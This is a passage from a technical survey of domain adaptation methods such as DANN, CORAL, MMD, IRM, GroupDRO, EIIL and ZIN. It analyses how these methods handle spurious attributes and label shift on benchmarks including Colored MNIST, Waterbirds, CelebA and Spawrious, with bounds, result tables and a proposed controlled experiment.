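Two details link the gains to label frequencies more firmly than the earlier digit experiments could. On the reduced digits, using the true weights to reweight only the matching penalty raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the label loss raised it to 84.5%. DANN's mistakes also followed the pattern the bound predicts. With a reduced USPS as the source and MNIST as the target, digits 0 to 4 were more common in the target than in the source, so the predictions could not match across the two and still be correct for every digit. DANN labelled 26% of threes as fives, 18% of fours as nines and 16% of ones as eights, but it was right on more than 91% of each digit from 5 to 9.

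Reweighting needs accurate weights, but the procedure may not find them. It starts with every weight equal to 1. In the 30/70 example, a classifier that uses the background predicts "waterbird" for half the photographs at each reserve, so the equations return weights of exactly 1 and the penalty for the background remains zero. The true weights would make the penalty positive, because they would raise the background's frequency in the source to 79%, against 50% in the target. A classifier that uses the bill would recover the true weights. In the digit experiments, the estimated weights were much closer to the true ones than weights calculated from DANN's predictions, but they were not exact.

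### Why a constant association remains

In the 30/70 example, the background's frequency within each class differs between the two reserves. Water is behind every waterbird at the first reserve and behind 71% of them at the second, so reweighting with the true weights rejects the background. If the background's association with the label were the same at both reserves, reweighting would not reject it.

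Suppose there is water behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds at both reserves, with waterbirds still at 30% and 70%. Water then appears in 32% of the photographs at the first reserve and 68% at the second, so marginal matching penalizes the background along with the bill. Reweighting the first reserve raises its figure to

$$0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.05=0.68,$$

which removes the penalty for both features. The correction cannot separate them, because each has the same distribution within each class at both reserves. If the bills are blurred again, the label loss will reward using the background.

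Reweighting can also miss an association that does change. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, labels are balanced in training and test, so the true weights are all 1 and reweighted matching is the same as marginal matching. A classifier that uses colour yields the correct weights but is wrong on 90% of the test images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted matching implies generalized label shift if each class occupies a separate region of feature space and that region is the same in source and target. Colour does not meet that condition, because both classes contain red and green images.

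Generalized label shift does hold for the constant background, so the theorem's guarantee applies. The rule's error is 5% at each reserve, and the total of 0.10 is exactly the maximum the theorem allows, but the rule still misclassifies every waterbird over land.

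## Worst-group accuracy under matching methods

Average accuracy can be high even if the classifier always gets one group wrong, so a benchmark has to score each group separately. To test the argument about matching, it must also keep label and attribute frequencies equal across environments, because a difference in either changes what the penalty removes. How researchers choose the penalty's weight also matters, because some selection rules use labels that would be unavailable in practice. None of the benchmarks below meets all of these conditions.

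### Colored MNIST in DomainBed

The Colored MNIST experiment in DomainBed comes closest. It uses the three environments described earlier, in which colour indicates the right label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images. In all three, shape indicates the right label for 75% of the images, and each colour covers about half of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold out each environment in turn and train on the other two.

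Of these three rounds, only the one that hides the 10% environment tests the argument, because colour predicts the label in both of its training environments. In the other two rounds, the 10% environment is part of the training data, and the relation between colour and label is reversed from one training environment to the other. Colour is then right on only 45% or 50% of the training images, so even ERM gains little from using it. With settings chosen on the training environments, ERM, IRM and the four matching methods all scored between 71.8% and 73.3% in those rounds. The main results table reports only the average over the three rounds, 52.0% for ERM and 51.5% for DANN, which obscures that each method scored 10% in one round and above 72% in the other two.

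For each method and hidden environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models with 20 random settings and chose among them by three different rules:

- **Training environments:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave one environment out:** train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, repeat for each training environment, and retrain on all of them with the best settings.
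- **Test environment:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the hidden environment, considering only the final version of each of the 20 models.

They do not consider the last rule a valid way to benchmark methods, because it uses test labels. The next table gives percentage accuracy with the 10% environment hidden, averaged over three repetitions of the whole study.

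| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen by leaving one out | Chosen on test environment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 10.2 | 29.3 |
| CORAL | 10.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MMD | 10.5 | 22.8 | 50.2 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 10.4 | 11.8 | 40.5 |
| IRM | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |

The first column matches the 10% expected of a network that follows colour, but it is weak evidence about the methods. A network that follows colour is right on about 85% of the validation images, while one that follows shape can reach only 75%. The rule therefore rejects any network that has learned to ignore colour, including those that IRM produced.

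Leaving one environment out for validation does not help, because there are only two training environments. With only one left, DANN, CORAL and MMD have no second environment to match it with, and the IRM penalty is already zero at ERM's solution. The validation scores therefore do not measure what the penalties do with two environments.

In the other two rounds, this rule made results worse. It trains on one environment and validates on another where the link between colour and label is reversed. A network that relies on colour then scores far below 50% in validation, so one that has learned nothing looks better. ERM's test accuracy in those rounds fell from about 73% to about 46%, which suggests that the rule often picked settings under which the network barely learned. This may also explain the 22.8% for MMD in the table. Its standard error is 10.5 points, which is what two repetitions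 near 10% and one near 50% would produce.

The last column is the most informative. Selecting models with test labels raised ERM's accuracy from 10% to 30%, although ERM has no penalty to tune. DANN and CORAL did no better than ERM, with standard errors of just over one point. The search covered DANN weights from 0.01 to 100, so a poorly chosen weight probably does not explain its result. The argument predicts this lack of improvement for marginal matching when each colour is equally common in every environment.

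Colour's association with the label differs between the two training environments, so class-conditional matching and IRM have a difference to detect. IRM beats ERM by 35 points, and class-conditional DANN beats it by about 10. IRM's penalty weights ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about 60% of its settings should lie above 19, the value at which shape gives the lower objective in the two-bit version. Every selection rule chose from the same 20 settings, but only the rule with test labels picked the useful ones.

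MMD's score of 50.2% is higher than expected for a marginal matching method, probably because the selected networks lost both cues rather than learning to rely on shape. A network that gives the same answer for every image also scores about 50% in this environment, and its features match perfectly. Under the test-environment rule, it would beat any network that follows colour. MMD's standard error of only 0.3 points supports this explanation. Separate accuracies for the two labels would settle whether the networks give a constant answer, because such an answer is right on all of one label and none of the other.

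DomainBed's six other datasets do not test the argument, because their environments differ in the appearance of the images, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expect the relation between image and label to stay the same. The paper also reports average accuracy, not accuracy by group. Across all seven datasets, with settings chosen on the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2%, MMD 66.8%, DANN 66.4% and class-conditional DANN 66.1%. DANN scored 1.3 points higher than ERM on VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, and 2.8 points lower on DomainNet, which ranges from photographs to quick drawings.

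The study involved 45,900 trained networks, and the differences between selection rules were often larger than those between methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for domain generalization is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. That requirement is hard to meet for Colored MNIST, because any rule that rewards accuracy on the two training environments favours models that use colour, and avoiding this requires access to either the test labels or the attribute.

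### A single minority group as the target

Domain adaptation methods also have access to unlabelled target images. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) use this setting in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* to test matching on groups where ordinary training gives poor accuracy. They divide each of three datasets into four groups by label and attribute. Three groups form the labelled source, and the fourth, a minority group, is the target.

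Waterbirds is a standard dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and its target group is waterbirds over land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled by whether the person has blond hair. The attribute is gender, and the target group is blond men. In Colored MNIST, the target group is green images with label 0.

These targets are difficult because the source contains no labelled examples from the target group. Every source bird over land is a landbird, no man in the source has blond hair, and every green source image has label 1. The target's attribute value therefore always predicts the wrong label.

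Kim and colleagues had 56 unlabelled target images for Waterbirds, 1,387 for CelebA and 2,998 for Colored MNIST. They chose every method's settings using ten labelled target images per class. This gives each method some help that unsupervised adaptation does not normally allow.

The table shows accuracy on the target group in per cent. GroupDRO is group distributionally robust optimization, applied here to groups instead of environments.

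| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, source only | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| Conditional adversarial network | 46.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 |
| MMD with several kernels | 45.1 | 27.7 | 2.8 |
| CORAL | 50.9 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| GroupDRO, source only | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| GroupDRO, with labelled target data | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

DANN was about 12 points worse than ERM on both photograph datasets, even though it was trained with unlabelled images of the target group. All four matching methods were worse than ERM on CelebA. On Waterbirds, CORAL was 2.5 points better than ERM, but its reported spread was 2.9 points. The conditional adversarial network gives its domain classifier the predicted label as well as the features. True target labels are not available, so the predicted labels for the target can be wrong in the same way as the final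 classifier's predictions.

GroupDRO's high scores with labelled target data show that the networks can learn to recognize these groups. The comparison with the other methods in that row is unfair because GroupDRO had labels that they lacked.

Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results to matching spurious attributes instead of features causally related to the label. That may be part of the explanation, but this design cannot separate it from the effect of label shift, because the source contains both labels and the target contains only one. The target also contains only one attribute value, so the frequency of the attribute differs too.

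Label shift alone could produce a low score. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the source birds are waterbirds and the classifier's source error is $\varepsilon_S$. Every target bird is a waterbird, so the earlier bound for exactly matched features gives

$$\text{target accuracy}\le s+\varepsilon_S .$$

If a quarter of the source birds were waterbirds and the source error were 5%, target accuracy could not exceed 30%, whether or not the model still used the background. Approximate matching loosens this limit but still pushes target accuracy down. DANN's accuracy losses on Waterbirds and CelebA are therefore good evidence that marginal matching can harm a minority group, but only weak evidence about which features caused the harm.

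A target with a single label also makes high scores hard to interpret. A network that labeled every photograph "waterbird" would be right on every target image, including those used to choose its settings. Kim and colleagues report 87.3% on Waterbirds, 85.0% on CelebA and 7.5% on Colored MNIST for their own method, which trains against a range of possible target distributions. The method's accuracy on the other three groups would help in interpreting these scores, but the results table does not include it.

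Kim and colleagues describe their Colored MNIST task as telling the digit 0 from the digit 1, but they list 29,000 training images, and MNIST has only about 14,000 zeros and ones. The labels probably stand for groups of digits, as they do in Arjovsky and colleagues' version. The usual label noise, which limits a classifier based on shape to 75% accuracy, would explain why GroupDRO reaches only 73.1% when it has target labels.

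### Digits without a built-in shortcut

Kim and colleagues also ran the same matching methods on ordinary digit adaptation between MNIST, USPS and SVHN (photographed house numbers), choosing the settings the same way. They drew equal numbers of unlabelled target images for each digit, and MNIST and USPS are roughly balanced, so label shift between those two is small. They did not add an attribute that predicts the digit in the source and misleads in the target.

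The next table gives target accuracy in per cent with 100 unlabelled target images per digit and, after the slash, with 10.

| Method | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, source only | 59.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| DANN | 66.0 / 61.2 | 82.0 / 74.3 | 74.8 / 51.1 |
| CORAL | 75.4 / 63.6 | 90.4 / 85.4 | 75.9 / 64.7 |
| MMD with several kernels | 50.0 / 48.3 | 63.3 / 41.3 | 57.6 / 32.1 |
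| Conditional adversarial network | 63.4 / 56.9 | 80.8 / 62.0 | 58.3 / 54.8 |

With 100 images per digit, DANN gained 18.6 points from MNIST to USPS, and CORAL gained 27. Both also helped in the other two directions. These gains rule out broken implementations of DANN and CORAL as the reason the same matching objective failed on the minority groups.

The gains depend on having enough target data. With 10 images per digit, DANN's accuracy from USPS to MNIST fell to 51.1%, below ERM. Waterbirds provided only 56 target images, so part of DANN's loss of accuracy there could come from having too few images to estimate the target distribution well. Data scarcity is a less convincing explanation for CelebA, which provided more target images than any of the digit tasks.

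MMD did not improve on ERM in any direction. Matching can therefore help when environments differ mostly in writing style and image quality, but the choice of distance matters.

### A 2026 comparison scored by group

In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) compared the worst-group accuracy of DANN, class-conditional DANN, CORAL, MMD and IRM on several datasets. Their own method, eX2L, trains a second classifier to recognize the attribute and discourages the label classifier from relying on the same parts of the image. All the main experiments used a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet.

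The Colored MNIST environments are those of Arjovsky and colleagues. Waterbirds and CelebA each have two training environments, made by changing the proportions of the four groups. The percentages below are calculated from the published group sizes.

| Environment | Attribute frequency | Label frequency | Label frequency for each attribute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, mostly land | 70% land | 20% waterbirds | 12% over land, 39% over water |
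| Waterbirds, balanced | 51% land | 25% waterbirds | 12% over land, 39% over water |
| CelebA, balanced | 48% men | 11% blond | 2% of men, 20% of women |
| CelebA, fewer men | 36% men | 18% blond | 2% of men, 27% of women |

Attribute and label frequencies differ across environments in both datasets, so a marginal penalty can penalise a feature that encodes the attribute. In Waterbirds, the background's frequency differs much more than the bird's. A feature that recorded only the background would incur about ten times the DANN penalty of one that identified every bird correctly. Marginal matching should therefore favour the core feature in Waterbirds, which is the opposite of the case the argument describes.

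The Waterbirds environments are also unusual in that a given background predicts the bird equally well in both. Because this relationship is stable, the IRM penalty does not discourage a network from using the background.

The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings. During training, they kept the version of each model with the highest mean of two validation scores, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. This rule requires an attribute label for every validation image. They do not state which environments these images came from.

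Worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, was as follows.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 25.1 | 23.7 | 39.6 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
| CORAL | 59.2 | 85.4 | 82.4 |
| MMD | 62.0 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 21.0 | 84.7 | 80.6 |
| IRM | 64.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| GroupDRO | 63.8 | 86.0 | 84.1 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, every matching method beat ERM by more than 40 points in worst-group accuracy, but the penalties are unlikely to be the main reason. On Waterbirds, IRM scored within about one point of the matching methods, although its penalty does not discourage using the background. The similar gains more likely come from something that IRM and the matching methods share and ERM lacks.

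Sampling is one possible explanation for the gap. Medina and colleagues trained ERM on batches drawn at random from all the data, but drew equal numbers of images from each environment for IRM and the matching methods. They did not run ERM with environment-balanced batches. In their preliminary tests, one version of eX2L scored 18% in the worst validation group of Waterbirds with random batches and 86% with group-balanced batches. Balancing environments is a much weaker intervention than balancing groups, because waterbirds over land would still make up only about 7% of the training images, so it may not explain the whole gap.

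The ERM result on Waterbirds is also unstable. Its standard deviation over the three runs was 21 points, compared with less than 4 for every other method in the table. In Kim and colleagues' test, ERM reached 48.4% on waterbirds over land, even though it had trained on no examples from that group. The low baseline in the 2026 comparison therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of the other methods.

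#### The conflict over Colored MNIST

DANN's worst-group accuracy of 66.4% on Colored MNIST seems to contradict the DomainBed results. Its average accuracy was almost the same, at 67.3%, so the DANN networks must have relied mostly on shape. According to the calculations for the two-bit version, however, marginal matching would leave colour in place.

The selection rule can favour a network that follows shape even if the penalty has no effect. On validation images from the two training environments, a network that follows colour has an average accuracy of 85% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so its selection score is 42.5%. A network that follows shape has 75% on both measures, so its score is 75%. This rule would therefore choose the shape network, whereas DomainBed's rule for the same images would choose the colour network.

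Selection alone cannot explain the difference between DANN and ERM, because both used the same selection rule and ERM reached only 25.1%. Adversarial training may be less stable and pass through more varied solutions, giving the rule a wider choice, or the difference in sampling may be responsible. The result for class-conditional DANN adds to the doubt. It scored 21.0% here, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, although it should detect colour more easily than plain DANN and did better in DomainBed when test labels guided selection.

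The two studies also differ in architecture and in when they stop training. DomainBed used a small convolutional network for Colored MNIST and allowed only final models under the test-environment rule. The 2026 comparison used ResNet-50 and stopped early based on group scores. The 66.4% shows that training with a DANN penalty can yield a network that uses shape, but experiments that vary these factors one at a time are needed to tell whether the penalty removed colour.

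#### Dogs on changing backgrounds

Spawrious is a dataset of generated images of dogs, with breed as the label and background as the attribute. In its one-to-one version, most training images of a breed have the same background, and some images of every breed share a common background. In the many-to-many version, each breed appears with two backgrounds. The test images pair breeds with backgrounds in combinations that are absent from the training data.

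Medina and colleagues used the dataset's own environments but do not report how often each background or breed occurs in them, so it is unclear whether marginal matching would leave the background features in place. A network could also learn which backgrounds go with which breed and give them a common code, as Galstyan and colleagues found with coloured digits.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the easy one-to-one test and the hard many-to-many test, with standard deviations over three runs.

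| Method | One-to-one, easy | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
| DANN | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 55.4 ± 9.3 |
| CORAL | 86.4 ± 3.0 | 53.7 ± 4.7 |
| MMD | 86.2 ± 2.9 | 54.4 ± 4.7 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 85.2 ± 2.9 | 48.2 ± 12.4 |
| IRM | 86.2 ± 3.1 | 35.2 ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 54.4 ± 1.4 |

ERM is a stronger baseline here, and matching loses almost all of its advantage. The gains on the easy test are one to four points. On the hard test, none of the matching methods is clearly better than ERM.

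For the hard test, Medina and colleagues also compared features between the training and test environments, using a linear version of MMD that compares only their averages. The distance was 19.1 for ERM and 3.6 for DANN, so DANN had removed most of the measured difference between environments, yet its worst-group accuracy was only half a point higher than ERM's. The distance for eX2L was 2.8, close to DANN's, but the best version of eX2L reached 66.3% in the worst group. The exact ratios mean little because these distances depend on the scale of the features, but the comparison suggests that similar amounts of matching can go with quite different accuracy.

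On Waterbirds, the distance between the average features of photographs with land and water backgrounds was 144 for ERM, 128 for GroupDRO and 20 for eX2L. GroupDRO's features separated the backgrounds almost as widely as ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 85.1% to 87.5% for the versions of eX2L. A classifier can therefore do well on the worst group while its features still contain the spurious attribute, as long as its predictions do not rely on that attribute.

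Larger pretrained networks could change these comparisons. On the hard Spawrious test, GroupDRO was 13.2 points ahead of ERM with ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent image network, but half a point behind with ResNet-50. Medina and colleagues did not run the matching methods with ConvNeXt-Base, and the ResNet-50 results are a poor guide to how they would perform with it.

### The missing controlled experiment

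The DomainBed results support the argument in the case where each colour appears equally often in every environment but its association with the label varies. Under the most generous selection rule, DANN and CORAL did no better than ERM, while methods that take the label into account did better. None of these benchmarks isolates the harder case, in which the association is also constant.

Pasting birds onto backgrounds would make that experiment straightforward, because researchers can set every frequency. In each of two training environments, half the birds would be waterbirds and half the backgrounds would be water. One environment would also have a bluish tint unrelated to the bird. The tint would be a check on the method, since a working penalty should remove it.

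The experiment would then vary only the association between bird and background. In one condition, the background would match the bird 90% of the time in both environments. In the others, it would match 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other, or 99% and 81%. The average stays at 90%, so using the background would lower ERM's training loss by about the same amount in every condition. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the gap between environments in this way for IRM but did not include DANN, CORAL or MMD.

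Researchers would need to train each method with the same network, batches and training time as ERM, and report results for every penalty weight, not just the selected one. They would test on equal numbers of photographs from all four groups and report each group's accuracy. They could then apply several selection rules to the same trained models to show how much of any gain came from attribute labels in the validation data.

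Another control would be to run each matching method with randomly shuffled environment labels. The penalty would then have no real difference between environments to remove, but would still disturb training. If worst-group accuracy rose as much with shuffled labels as with true labels, the gain would have to come from that disturbance, not from matching.

If the argument is right, DANN will remove the tint in the constant condition but have about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM. Class-conditional matching and IRM should do no better there, but they should gain as the gap widens. It would be strong evidence against the argument if DANN showed a large, repeatable gain in the constant condition with the true environment labels but not with shuffled ones.

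## What extra information removes the attribute

If the background matches the bird equally often at every reserve, comparing reserves cannot show that the background is spurious. Training then needs other information to tell the background from the bill. Researchers have tried adding features they already trust, labels for the attribute, an assumption about what a network learns first, and the order in which the data arrived. Only some of these work when the association is the same at every reserve.

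### Features known to be stable

Wu and colleagues start from conditionally invariant components, which are features whose distribution within each class is the same in the source and the target. Such a feature can therefore serve as an anchor in place of the missing target labels. If a classifier's predictions mostly agree with the anchor in the source but mostly disagree in the target, the relation between the classifier's features and the label has probably reversed in the target.

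Their first theorem on this turns the comparison into a bound. Let $g$ be a classifier built on the anchor, $h$ any other classifier, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ the shares of source and target examples on which the two disagree. If label frequencies are the same in both environments, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\ge\;\varepsilon_S(h)+D_T-D_S-2\,\varepsilon_S(g).$$

Wherever $g$ is right, $h$ is wrong exactly when it disagrees with $g$. In each environment, the error rate of $h$ therefore differs from its rate of disagreement with $g$ by at most the error rate of $g$. The error rate of $g$ is the same in both environments because the anchor is stable within each class, so we can bound the error rate of $h$ in the target environment without target labels.

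The bound is weak unless the anchor is accurate. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, colour and shape disagree on 32.5% of the pooled training images and 70% of the test images. With shape as the anchor, the lower bound on the colour rule's test error is only $0.15+0.70-0.325-0.50=0.025$, while the true error is 0.90. If shape were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, the bound would rise to 0.725.

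Wu and colleagues saw the same dependence in their experiments. The bound was far from the true error on synthetic data, where the anchor classifier was about 80% accurate, but close to it on rotated digits, where the classifier was over 90% accurate. They also applied the bound only to examples on which the anchor classifier was confident. On the synthetic data, this was enough to show that some models trained with marginal matching classified fewer than half of those examples correctly.

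### Matching jointly with the anchor

An anchor can also change what training keeps. Wu and colleagues propose JointDIP, which matches the learned representation $\phi(X)$ and the anchor $a(X)$ as a pair:

$$P_S\big(\phi(X),a(X)\big)=P_T\big(\phi(X),a(X)\big).$$

Under ordinary matching on Colored MNIST, a network can satisfy the penalty by dropping shape and keeping colour. With shape as the anchor, the penalty compares shape along with the network's features, whether or not the network uses shape. Colour agrees with shape on 67.5% of the training images but only 30% of the test images, so colour no longer satisfies the penalty. If the joint distribution of features and shape must match exactly, the network can keep only shape or a constant. With a DANN-style penalty in the two-bit version, shape alone has the lowest objective of the options once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.4.

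The supporting theorem assumes that the label causes the inputs, that labels are balanced and that the features are linear. If the anchor's average differs between every pair of classes, features that satisfy joint matching are stable within each class. If the representation also has at least as many dimensions as the anchor, the resulting classifier's target error is no higher than that of the best classifier on the anchor alone. The theorem also shows that exact marginal matching without the anchor can swap the classes.

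In the experiments, the anchor came from class-conditional matching across several labelled sources. Each dataset contained a cue whose relation to the label reversed between the last source and the target:

- **Synthetic data:** six of 18 inputs reversed, six had shifting averages and six were stable.
- **Digits:** a white bar appeared on 90% of one class and 10% of the other, and the target swapped the two. The digits were also rotated by a different angle in each environment.
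- **Faces:** the label was whether the person was smiling, and the reversing cue was a slightly open mouth. Whether the photograph was in colour also predicted smiling. In version A this second cue reversed among the sources, and in version B it did not.

The table gives target accuracy in per cent. "Last source" means the method minimized its label loss on that source only. Joint matching also used labels from the other sources, through its anchor.

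| Method | Synthetic | Digits | Faces A | Faces B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, last source | 58.9 | 87.8 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| ERM, all sources | 75.3 | 88.7 | 77.2 | 89.6 |
| Class-conditional matching, all sources | 81.8 | 89.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 |
| Marginal matching, last source | 34.5 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Marginal matching, all sources | 82.0 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 90.4 |
| Joint matching, last source | 85.4 | 93.5 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
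| GroupDRO | 81.3 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 91.6 |

On the synthetic data, marginal matching was 93.5% accurate on the source but did worse than guessing on the target. Its classifier put large weights on the reversing inputs, while the joint version gave them small ones. But Wu and colleagues deliberately chose a last source in which the cue misleads. Marginal matching with all the sources reached 82.0%, probably because the cue had already reversed among them and was less useful for lowering the label loss. Joint matching added only a few points to that. On version B of the faces, joint matching did worse than GroupDRO and even worse than ERM trained on all the sources.

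The method also needs the data to contain stable features. In a synthetic test with none, class-conditional matching scored 55.9%. Joint matching still reached 86.8%, but marginal matching, without an anchor, did slightly better. On DomainNet, with infographics as the target, joint matching scored 66.0% and marginal matching 75.9%, although marginal matching's score varied widely between runs.

For the bird photographs, an anchor helps only if the association between bird and background differs at some reserve. Suppose that at both training reserves the bill indicates the correct class 90% of the time and the background 95%, with independent errors within each class. Bill and background then agree on 86% of photographs at each reserve, so joint matching between the reserves keeps the background. At a third reserve, where each bird is equally common over land and water, they would agree on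 only 50%. Unlabelled photographs from that reserve would therefore reveal that the background is spurious.

Even then, the choice of anchor matters. Both the bill and the background pass class-conditional matching across the first two reserves, so either could become the anchor. If the background did, joint matching with the third reserve would rule out the bill. Wu and colleagues suggest asking experts for plausible anchors as an alternative to estimating them, and the expert's knowledge would be essential here.

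### Labels for the attribute

Attribute labels allow training to compare groups instead of environments. GroupDRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss in group $g$. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write this as a weighted average of the losses under the worst possible weights. The two forms are equivalent, because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss. For deep networks, a practical algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses during training and lowers the others, so that the next updates concentrate on the groups that the model handles badly.

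If the bill rule is wrong on 10% of each group in the 1,000 bird photographs, ERM selects the background and GroupDRO selects the bill. This holds whether or not the association varies between reserves, because the background is misleading in 50 of the photographs.

GroupDRO works only if someone has labelled the right attribute. If they labelled the bluish tint instead of the background, each group would contain one kind of bird with one tint. If the tint is unrelated to the background, the background rule would still be right on 95% of every group, so GroupDRO would select it over a rule based on the bill. Using the reserves as groups has the same weakness.

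A large network can also memorize a small group. Only 56 training photographs in the Waterbirds dataset show waterbirds over land, and ERM reached 100% training accuracy on the dataset in Creager and colleagues' experiments. Once the loss is near zero in every group, reweighting the groups has little effect, even if the network has memorized those 56 photographs without learning what waterbirds look like. Limits on memorization, such as weight decay or early stopping, therefore matter to the method.

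#### Retraining only the last layer

If ERM has already learned to represent the bill, a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group may be enough. Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor and fits a new linear classifier on that set, which is the only data that needs attribute labels.

Suppose the frozen features record the bill and the background separately, each coded as plus or minus one, with independent errors within each class. A logistic classifier fitted to the original photographs gives the bill a weight of $\ln(0.90/0.10)\approx2.20$ and the background a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$, so its prediction follows the background when the two cues disagree. In a group-balanced set, the background carries no information about the bird, so refitting the classifier on that set reduces the background's weight to zero and leaves the bill's at 2.20. Accuracy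 is then 90% in every group, although the features still contain the background.

This account fits the earlier result of Darbinyan and colleagues, who raised worst-group accuracy by training a linear classifier on fixed features with balanced backgrounds. Those features came from ImageNet pretraining, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how often ERM on spuriously correlated photographs learns the core feature. A network also has many more than two features, and a linear classifier could use chance patterns to fit a very small balanced set.

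Retraining cannot recover a feature that the network has discarded. Exact marginal matching on Colored MNIST leaves only colour in the representation. A classifier then retrained on that representation, using a set where colour and label are unrelated, can do no better than guessing.

### Environments inferred from a model's mistakes

When nobody has labelled the attribute, the errors of an ordinary model may reveal it. Environment inference for invariant learning, or EIIL, uses them to create its own environments. Creager and colleagues first train a reference model, usually with ERM, and keep it fixed. They give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and define the loss of that environment as

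$$\tilde R^e=\frac{\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i q_i(e)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the reference model's loss on example $i$. They then choose the probabilities that make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible, and train a new model with IRM or GroupDRO on the resulting environments.

If the reference model predicts the class from the background alone, the most informative split puts the 950 photographs it classifies correctly in one environment and the 50 it misclassifies in the other. The background's accuracy is then 100% in the first environment and 0% in the second. The bill's accuracy is 90% in both, provided its errors are independent of the background's within each class. IRM can now reject the background, even though the original reserves were statistically identical.

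Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on Waterbirds, using GroupDRO for the final training. EIIL put most examples from the two minority groups in the same inferred environment. It raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. GroupDRO with true group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with group labels. In the comments experiment, they chose every method's settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even EIIL benefited from some group labels.

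The extra information here is the assumption that the reference model relies mainly on the spurious cue. On Waterbirds, inference worked better when the reference model was only partly trained. Creager and colleagues suspect that ERM learns easy features, such as background colour, early in training. A fully trained reference model also makes few training errors, so there is little to base a split on.

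"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" tests the assumption that the reference model relies on colour by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. At the usual rate of 25%, colour predicts the training label better than shape does, and EIIL scored 68.4% on the test images, against 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. When fewer than 10% of labels were flipped, shape became the better cue and ERM learned it, so ERM did well but EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was hand-coded to follow colour.

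In the bird photographs, if the reference model relied on the bill, the split would separate the 900 photographs where the bill gives the right label from the 100 where it gives the wrong one. The bill would then look completely unstable, while the background would give the right label 95% of the time in both environments. The final training would therefore wrongly discard the bill.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the stable feature

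A better way of splitting the data would not remove this dependence on assumptions. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels pooled from several environments do not identify the invariant features. Their example uses two binary features. Pooled over two equally large environments, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ 85% of the time, with independent errors. At least two processes could have produced these data:

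| Process | $X_1$ agrees with label | $X_2$ agrees with label | Invariant feature |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Colored MNIST | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% | $X_1$ |
| Roles reversed | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% | $X_2$ |

Each pair of percentages gives the two environments in order. Pooling the data and discarding the environment labels gives the two processes exactly the same distribution. A learning rule that uses only the pooled data must treat them alike, so it fails to isolate the invariant feature in at least one of them. By the general theorem, for any such distribution, another process with different invariant features can generate the same data.

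To check this with networks, Lin and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and shape misleads in the test environment. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL succeeded on the standard version and failed on the reversed one because ERM relies mainly on colour in both, so EIIL treats colour as spurious each time. IRM succeeded on both because the environment labels showed which association varied.

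Lin and colleagues propose recording an additional variable $Z$ for each example, such as its date or location. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into $K$ environments using only $Z$, while training a representation $\phi$ and a shared classifier $w$:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\max_{\rho,w_1,\ldots,w_K}\;R(w,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\phi)-R_k(w_k,\phi)\big].$$

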